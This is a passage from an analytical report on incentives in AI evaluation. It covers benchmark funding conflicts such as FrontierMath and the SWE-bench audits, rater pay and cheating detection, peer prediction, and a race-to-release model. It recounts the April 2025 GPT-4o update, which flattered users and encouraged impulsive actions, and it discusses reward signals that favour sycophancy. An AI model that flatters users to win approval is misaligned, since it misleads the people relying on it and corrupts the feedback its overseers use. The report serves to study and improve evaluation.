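The public loses about £2 million of net benefit because the maker stops early, but the maker would earn nothing by doing the larger amount. Private makers underinvest for any *α* below 1, given the usual assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs. How much they underinvest depends on *α*, whose value Esposito and Zhang list as an open question.

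### Which subjects get tested

The share *α* probably depends on what a test measures. A developer with a strong coding model can turn a good coding score into sales, so it has a reason to pay for the test. A test of whether a model treats speakers of a dialect unfairly mainly helps people who may not be customers, and a bad result could cost the developer business. If *α* were 0.05 for the dialect test, its maker would do 0.34 units of work in the example above, about a third of the work on a test with an *α* of 0.25.

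Low investment could be one reason for the sparse reporting on bias, privacy and environmental harm that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found.

Counting the tests in each subject can mislead. A hacking benchmark measures both a selling point and a danger, so a count of capability tests against safety tests depends on which category it is put in. A count also gives a short questionnaire the same weight as a study that took months. Comparing the money or working hours spent on each subject would show the imbalance better.

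### Control over the questions

Whoever controls a test can change a ranking without falsifying any scores. Suppose model A scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, while model B scores 65 and 78. With equal weights, B leads 71.5 to 70. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, A leads 72 to 70.2.

Esposito and Zhang extend their model to let a company spend effort on raising the weights of questions that suit it. The company gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when the test's design is easier to influence. Esposito and Zhang expect companies to influence tests mostly through the choice of questions, which amounts to giving each question a weight of one or zero. A test owner can also decide when to retire a test. The model shows that companies have a motive to influence test design, but measuring the effect requires evidence from actual tests.

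### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with professional mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, an arrangement that drew strong criticism the following month (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

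Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

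Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only before the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role even then. Epoch AI said its contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

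This access could give OpenAI an unfair advantage even if it never trained a model on the solutions. For example, it could test several versions of a model on the problems and release the best one, which its rivals could not do. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check this, and Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the held-out problems needed for an honest test of o3 did not exist yet.

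When Epoch AI later ran its own test of o3, the model scored lower than OpenAI had stated (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). That gap is weak evidence of misuse. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing time. The tests also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

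Better evidence comes from comparing scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report such comparisons for two OpenAI models. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them back |
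|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its models should do better on those problems. On Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of over-fitting. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but that difference is not statistically significant.

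The samples are too small to show whether OpenAI has an advantage. For the easier tiers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 points against OpenAI to 25 points in its favour, so the advantage could be sizeable. OpenAI also has the text of the 53 held-out problems in those tiers and could hire mathematicians to solve them. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. Measuring this gap for models from other developers, which have seen neither group, would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of advance knowledge.

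Epoch AI has done some later work on different terms. A charity, Schmidt Sciences, funded its *FrontierMath* set of open research problems, according to Epoch AI's announcement. Developers can pay to use the programs that check solutions, but Epoch AI promises to offer access on the same terms to all and never exclusively. It also tested xAI's Grok 4 for a fee, with no confidentiality agreement and with a commitment to publish whatever the result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. OpenAI kept its exclusive access to part of the main benchmark after a revision in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

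### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI has also audited coding tests on which its own models compete. SWE-bench Verified, which it helped create in 2024, consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model must repair each fault, and automated checks test whether the repair works. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's staff wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the small gain.

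OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its report, describes a staff review of the roughly 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected working repairs. If those checks rejected every working repair, a model that solved every sound task would score at most about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve honestly.

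The English version, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), also calls the test increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software's edit history.

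A developer that trails on a test gains if people stop trusting it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI also chose which tasks to examine in the first audit. Its staff concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so they were likely to find checks that were too strict and to miss checks that let bad repairs pass.

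Some evidence suggests that the audits were sound. Epoch AI also reviewed the first test and rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice from five months earlier, which is hard to explain as self-promotion. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also reproduced OpenAI's reported SWE-bench Pro results for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. None of this shows whether commercial interests affected which tests OpenAI audited or when.

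These faults also matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding tests to track dangerous capabilities under its safety framework. A test that rejects working fixes makes a model look less capable than it is, so staff could believe the model is below a danger threshold it has already crossed.

### Data sellers that run leaderboards

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, sells training data to model developers and publishes leaderboards ranking their models. In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive.

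Keeping test questions secret is the usual protection against gaming, but it doesn't help much when the company that writes them also sells training data. The company could sell data that closely resemble its test without leaking any answers. Its customers' models would then rise on its leaderboard, and their higher rankings would advertise the data. A part-owner of the company that competes on the leaderboard might also want questions that suit its own models.

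These business ties give Scale AI a motive to distort scores, but they do not show that any score is wrong. Distortion would be suggested if customers' models ranked higher on Scale AI's leaderboards than on independent tests of the same skills, or if Meta's models improved only on Scale AI's tests after the purchase. To make the first comparison, outsiders would need to know who buys which data, but those contracts are usually confidential. Mercor has a similar conflict of interest because it sells both data and evaluations.

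### The case for letting developers make tests

Barring developers from making tests would remove these conflicts but also lose much of the relevant expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | High cost, and little help to other test makers |
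| A government institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight | High cost, plus the work of coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Replication, freedom to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
| A developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less quality control |

Access to models is one of a developer's main advantages in making tests. Some tests require adjusting prompts and tools to a particular model many times, and companies are reluctant to give outsiders the access to do this before release because competitors might learn from it. A developer's staff can also start work on a test as soon as they notice a new ability. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, speed should count for more in choosing who makes the test.

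A company's own test can also expose its model's weaknesses, even when the ranking might look like favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on FrontierScience, a science benchmark OpenAI made, but the results also showed where the model fell short, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.

The expertise argument is stronger for designing a test than for running it or interpreting the results. Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable bodies to take a bigger role as the possible harm grows, when companies and outside evaluators both have other incentives. A developer could still contribute its knowledge, for example by writing questions that an outside body selects and runs.

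### Hidden and renewed questions

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how the test works, including who governs it, how experts write questions and when old questions retire. In their model, a test loses a fraction *δ* of its validity each period and gains an amount *A* from new questions:

*B(next period) = (1 − δ) · B + A*

If *A* and *δ* stay constant, validity settles at *A*/*δ*, which is 50 when *A* = 20 and *δ* = 0.4. If publishing the questions raises *δ* to 0.5, validity falls to 40, and the maker would need to add 25 units each period to restore it to 50. Publishing the procedures makes the organisation more accountable, which Esposito and Zhang assume raises *A*.

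The model leaves out a drawback of secrecy, that fewer people can find mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. But faulty checks also survived for about 18 months in SWE-bench Verified, a public test, so publishing the questions would not have been enough to catch the errors quickly. Both tests needed someone to spend time checking them carefully, and private makers undersupply that kind of work.

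Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems avoids some of this by using questions that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no funder could have received the answers. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. The code and problems are public. Once someone publishes a solution, Epoch AI can leave that problem out when comparing models trained afterwards.

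This approach is expensive and works only where a computer can verify an answer that no person knows. Epoch AI allows each model $300 per problem, or about $20,000 for a full run. Writing a proof in Lean can also be far harder than finding it. An 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had yet translated. No similar check exists for whether medical advice is good or a model is biased.

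### Public money and separate ownership

Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund tests the way they fund other scientific measurement, through institutes with legal protection from the companies they assess. In the worked example, the maker would do the ideal amount of work if a funder paid 75% of the costs, because the maker would then pay a quarter of the cost and capture a quarter of the benefit.

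But the funder needs to know *α* to set the right subsidy. If the maker actually captured half the benefit, it would do 1.59 units of work without help, for a net benefit of £8.8 million. With the 75% subsidy it would do 4 units, and the net benefit would fall to £8 million. The funder would also have to judge the quality of the work, which takes some of the same scarce expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues note that governments tend to be cautious with public money and slow to build skills in new fields.

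Under separate ownership, a company that sells models or training data could not own the tests that rank models. That would not replace the money such companies provide. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. In the model's terms, a developer will pay more for exclusive access because it captures a larger share of the benefit. Equal access is fairer to competitors but gives each developer a reason to wait for another to pay.

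A shared fund could reduce that problem if every developer had to contribute and none could see the questions early. Epoch AI's uniform fee is a voluntary version, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to pay.

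## User feedback and paid raters as sources of oversight

Expert-written test questions are expensive, so developers also rely on the judgements of users and paid raters. A user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. A rater, often hired through an online platform or a data supplier, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use these judgements to test a new model and to train it, so errors in them can change how the model behaves as well as how it scores.

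### From judgements to a training signal

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a developer collects many comparisons and trains a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also applies to models, turns the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that people prefer one to the other.

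The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

Careless judgements shrink the difference between two answers' scores. If 80% of careful raters prefer the first answer, the scores should differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the raters guess on 40% of items, only 68% of the labels favour the first answer, and the difference falls to 0.75. The first answer still scores higher, and with enough labels the developer can be confident of the order.

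Bias does more damage than random error, because extra labels don't correct it. Suppose a flattering answer is less accurate than a plain one, but 55% of users prefer it. With ten votes, the plain answer wins a majority about a quarter of the time. With ten thousand votes it almost never does, so collecting more feedback makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Quick judgements can also outweigh careful ones because there are more of them. Clicks cost a developer almost nothing, while a careful comparison may take several minutes and some research. If a developer pools 1,000 careful judgements with 99,000 quick ones and weights them equally, the careful ones make up 1% of the data.

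An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) suggests that raters' labels improve a reward model more when the raters can use tools. The same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons. For the first set they saw only the conversation and the two answers, for the second they also had guidance on what to look for, and for the third they could also use search engines and other AI models. All three sets improved an existing reward model. The gain was 1.1 points with guidance and 3.2 points with the full set of tools. The benefit of guidance alone is less certain than the benefit of the tools, because the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment.

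### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

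Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval 20%, the honest answer earns the higher reward, 7.4 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer earns more, 7.0 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically identified sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

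The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, users' preferences and usage patterns, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to please users would do well on the test. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on user approval, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the numbers.

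The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and publish known limitations with each update. In training, it planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but a user who comes to depend on a flattering model may stay satisfied for a long time.

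Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake. They omit the weights of the reward signals and the results of the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. The underlying problem also extends to paid raters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting evaluators' quirks without improving the answers. Raters' pay can add to their quirks.

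### How raters are paid

Paying raters per item rewards speed. If a rater earns £0.20 per comparison, careful work at two minutes per item brings in £6 an hour, while skimming at 20 seconds per item brings in £36. A bonus that only careful work could earn would have to average £1 per item, five times the base pay, to make the two equally profitable.

People who contribute exam questions to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, can earn $0.50 to $0.70 per question, and the rate rises with the number they deliver. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI and found that 41 mentioned only base pay for participants. Researchers who offered a bonus usually set its size by rule of thumb.

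Researchers can discourage skimming by preventing raters from finishing early. In studies of AI explanations for *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants could not answer until a timer ran out. The timer allowed for reading at 238 words a minute plus up to ten seconds, so participants waited up to 40 seconds for a 119-word explanation. They also gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, but could choose "unsure" at no cost. A timer removes most of what raters gain by skimming, but it can't make them read. The bonus works only if the researchers already know the right answers.

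Another option is to have raters compete. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) analyses a scheme in which two reviewers examine the same item and the better one receives a bonus if their work meets a quality standard. In theory, reviewers put in more effort than they would for flat pay if the bonus raises a careful reviewer's expected earnings by more than enough to compensate for the effort. The scheme still requires someone to judge which review is better.

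### Hidden check questions

A company can check how carefully raters work by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and paying a bonus to raters who answer those correctly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the others. They find candidates by using a reward model to pick the comparisons where its predictions are most certain, which human experts can then review.

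They tested the idea on 90 raters hired through the platform Prolific. Each rater chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right. For half the raters, the checks looked like ordinary questions. For the others, the same questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions, raters who passed | Accuracy on other questions, raters who failed | Gap |
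|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic checks separated good raters from poor ones more clearly, but the two gaps differ by only about 4 points, and each comes from just 45 raters. With two checks, someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of passing both, so some of the raters who passed may have been careless. The experiment also doesn't test whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because every rater was offered it. The other seven questions had fairly clear answers too, so the results may not carry over to difficult ones.

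Using more checks makes it harder to pass by guessing, since a rater who guesses between two answers gets ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts. It also makes the checks harder for raters to recognise and share. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. But raters adjust their effort to the test, and when it becomes precise, they can safely work just hard enough to pass. The company therefore gains less from extra checks than it would if raters' effort were fixed.

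The form of the bonus also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with one proportional to the share of checks passed. With *n* checks, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/*n* with the proportional one. Four times as many checks would cut the loss to a little under half with the all-or-nothing bonus and to a quarter with the proportional one.

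### Checking questions without a right answer

Many comparisons are matters of taste, so a careful rater may disagree with an expert. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one of the answers in every pair, and that the rater and the expert each have the same 70% chance of preferring it. A rater who is always careful would agree with the expert on 58% of items, and one who guesses on a fifth of them would agree on 56.4%. The expert would have to check nearly 4,000 items before that difference was twice the standard error.

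Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, even with the best possible statistical test, an expert would need to examine 100 to 500 items per rater on three of the four datasets they studied. They note that a company able to pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead.

Their cheaper alternative is to show a rater some items twice. If *η* is the share of items the rater treats carefully, and *δ* measures how inconsistent even a careful rater is, the two answers match with probability

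*1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2*

With *δ* = 0.1, a rater who is always careful makes the same choice on a repeated item 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of items does so 86% of the time. A hundred repeated items are usually enough to detect this difference. But the formula assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would pass the check without reading either answer.

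### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters based on how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so the company doesn't need to know the right answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and others. Later versions compare raters across many questions.

Suppose two raters are paid when they agree on whether an item is good or bad. Half the items are good, and raters who make an effort are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both guess at random, they agree 50% of the time. They therefore earn more by making an effort than by guessing, but they would earn the most by labeling everything "good", because they would then agree every time.

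The solution is to take the rate at which two raters agree on the same item and subtract the rate at which their answers match across different items. Careful raters' answers to different items match only by chance, because one rater's answer about item 1 should not help predict the other's answer about item 2. Raters who always give the same answer match on different items too, so the subtraction cancels out their agreement.

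| What both raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always give the same answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Raters also score higher when they are more accurate. A rater who is always right, paired with one who is right 80% of the time, scores 30 points. But a careful rater paired with a guesser scores nothing, because the guesser's answers contain no information. If all the other raters are guessing, a rater has no reason to stop guessing, so a company may still need some hidden checks to make careful work worthwhile.

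*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to AI models. One model's answer earns points when it helps a second AI system predict a third model's answer. The points can be used to evaluate or train models, which would reduce the need for human raters.

### Raters who use AI

Peer prediction assumes that raters can't coordinate without doing the work. AI models make coordination easy, even between raters who have never met. If two raters copy the same model, and it labels half the items good, they agree on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items, so they score 50 points, against 18 for honest work. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI models for a summarising task.

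They propose that the company also collect the AI model's answers, group the items by the model's answer, and compare items only within a group. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Raters who copy the model now always agree within a group, whether they rated the same item or different ones, so they score 0. Careful raters still agree on the same item 68% of the time, but now agree on different items about 53% of the time, so they score about 15 points.

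The company must guess which model the raters are using. If it guesses wrong and uses another model that is also right 70% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes, the copiers still score about 49 points. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data, where conditioning on a different model often left a strong link between AI labels and human labels.

The tests of the method covered ratings of offensive comments and 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. In one dataset, GPT-4's labels initially shared more information with a human rater's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. Under ordinary peer prediction, a rater who copied GPT-4 could therefore have outscored an expert. When the analysis controlled for a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the two experts' labels shared more information with each other than GPT-4's labels shared with the rater's.

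Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the human raters with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They measured how often each method ranked an honest rater above a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the comparisons of AI answers, the new method averaged 0.85, against 0.70 for standard peer prediction and 0.65 for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method scored 0.77 or below, while standard peer prediction scored 0.43 or below and so would have penalised honest raters more often than cheats. On the offensive comments, the new method improved on standard peer prediction by only 0.01 to 0.02.

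Raters who cheat in practice may be harder to catch. A rater could mix an honest opinion with the AI's answer, for example by reporting "yes" if either is yes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting such mixtures may require many items with known answers. The method also depends on human raters sharing something that the AI model lacks. The tests used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, so they don't show whether this still holds for the models raters can use in 2026.

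### Collusion and shared errors

Raters can also all follow a rule of their own, such as choosing the longer answer. If the longer answer is listed first half the time, they score 50 points, the same as if they had copied an AI model. They don't need to agree on the rule in advance, since a shortcut that occurs to one tired rater is likely to occur to others.

Suppose the longer answer is better 60% of the time. An expert who is always right, working among raters who always choose the longer answer, agrees with them on 60% of shared items and scores only 10 points. The expert would earn five times as much by choosing the longer answer too. The same problem arises when raters sincerely share a mistake, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers. Peer prediction then pays them for a bias that training should avoid.

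A company that suspects its raters of taking a particular shortcut can test for it with hidden checks, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. It can't do this for errors that it shares with its raters or has not yet noticed. Scoring AI judges by peer prediction could also miss shared errors, since models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

### Raters who want to influence the model

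Some raters care more about how the finished model behaves than about their pay. They might, for example, want it to favour certain political views. Training from human feedback is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing training methods are not strategyproof.

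In one of their examples, one rater cares only about one feature of an answer, say brevity, and a second rater cares only about another, say politeness. Answer A scores 1/2 on each feature, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. A method that maximises the total benefit chooses A, which gives each rater 1/2. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls from 1 to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the method chooses B. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater gets nothing.

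The damage can be much greater in a large group. In another example, one rater claims to care strongly about a feature that in fact matters to nobody, and the group's average benefit drops almost to zero.

Making training fully strategyproof can greatly reduce its average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. With ten raters, it could lose 90% of that benefit in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem under which, broadly, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can ignore an option that nearly everyone would like.

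A proposed compromise is to use the median of raters' preferences instead of the average. Suppose three raters want answers with levels of detail of 2, 5 and 6. The average is about 4.3, but the third rater can raise it to 6 by asking for 11. The median is 5 whether that rater asks for 6 or 11, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

The full method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each feature, then takes the median across raters for each feature. Because these estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. If the comparisons cover a wide enough range of answers, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater.

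Adding raters helps the median represent the group, but it also increases the effect of estimation errors. With *k* raters who each make *n* comparisons, the upper bound on the method's loss has one term proportional to 1/√*k* and another proportional to *k*/√*n*. Going from 25 raters to 100 halves the first term but quadruples the second if *n* stays the same. Each rater would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

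These results are theoretical and assume that training can adjust each feature separately. In practice, making an answer shorter may also make it less polite or less accurate. A median also protects only against a minority of dishonest raters. If most raters want flattering answers, sincerely or not, the median rater does too.

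## How the race to release affects testing and disclosure

Good raters and hidden checks help only if the developer waits for their results, and a developer that waits risks letting a rival release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this pressure with a simple game about a race to build the first powerful AI. Much of its reasoning applies whenever caution slows a competitor down.

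### The race model

In the game, *n* teams compete to finish first. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. When *μ* is large, the outcome depends mostly on capability, because a team can gain at most 1 point by cutting safety.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are:

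- 1 for the winner if its AI is safe
- 1 − *e* for every other team if the winner's AI is safe
- 0 for everyone after a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues use *e* for enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* is roughly the share of the prize that a company gets only by finishing first.

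Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s*·*e* more than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

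*s = μ/(en)*

If this value is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. But a team that takes full precautions while its rival does not will usually lose, so neither can secure that higher payoff alone.

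### More rivals and better information

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in this case. Each team is less likely to win, so the extra risk from its own carelessness does it less harm on average, while cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. It chooses a safety level *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. Suppose *Δ* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.5. The second team could overtake only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.2. If it stays behind, it gets 0.4 when the leader's AI is safe, which happens half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.2. It therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would have one if the leader chose a higher safety level. A team with a narrow lead can therefore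 take few precautions without being overtaken.

The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capability usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams cut safety most when they know that they are weak or that the race is close. But when both *μ* and *e* are low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More competitors can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from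 3.0% to 1.3%.

### How well the assumptions fit

Leaderboards and benchmarks show developers how close their released models are, although unreleased models stay secret. The leads are narrow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. Raman and colleagues found that the leader's margin over the tenth model on Arena had more than halved in about two years. In the race model, a leader with a small, visible margin takes few precautions.

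The game assumes a single winner, which fits AI development badly. First place changes often, and developers in second or fifth place still sell their models, so losing one round is less damaging than it is in the game. That corresponds to a lower *e* and a safer race. But developers race again with every release. If each release carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in twenty releases would be about 18%.

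In the game, the winner also shares fully in any disaster. A real company whose model harms outsiders may pay for only part of the damage, which gives it less reason for caution than the teams in the game have. But a smaller accident hurts the company responsible more than its rivals, through lost customers and lawsuits, which gives it a reason for caution that the game leaves out.

OpenAI's leaders dispute that earlier release always means less safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a statement in which they argued that wide access lets society build defences, much as seat belts and better roads made driving safer. This argument is more persuasive for faults that users can find and report than for an accident inside the company, which can happen before anyone outside has the model.

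Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The useful predictions are that caution should usually fall when competition is closer, the stakes are higher or there are more rivals.

### Shorter tests

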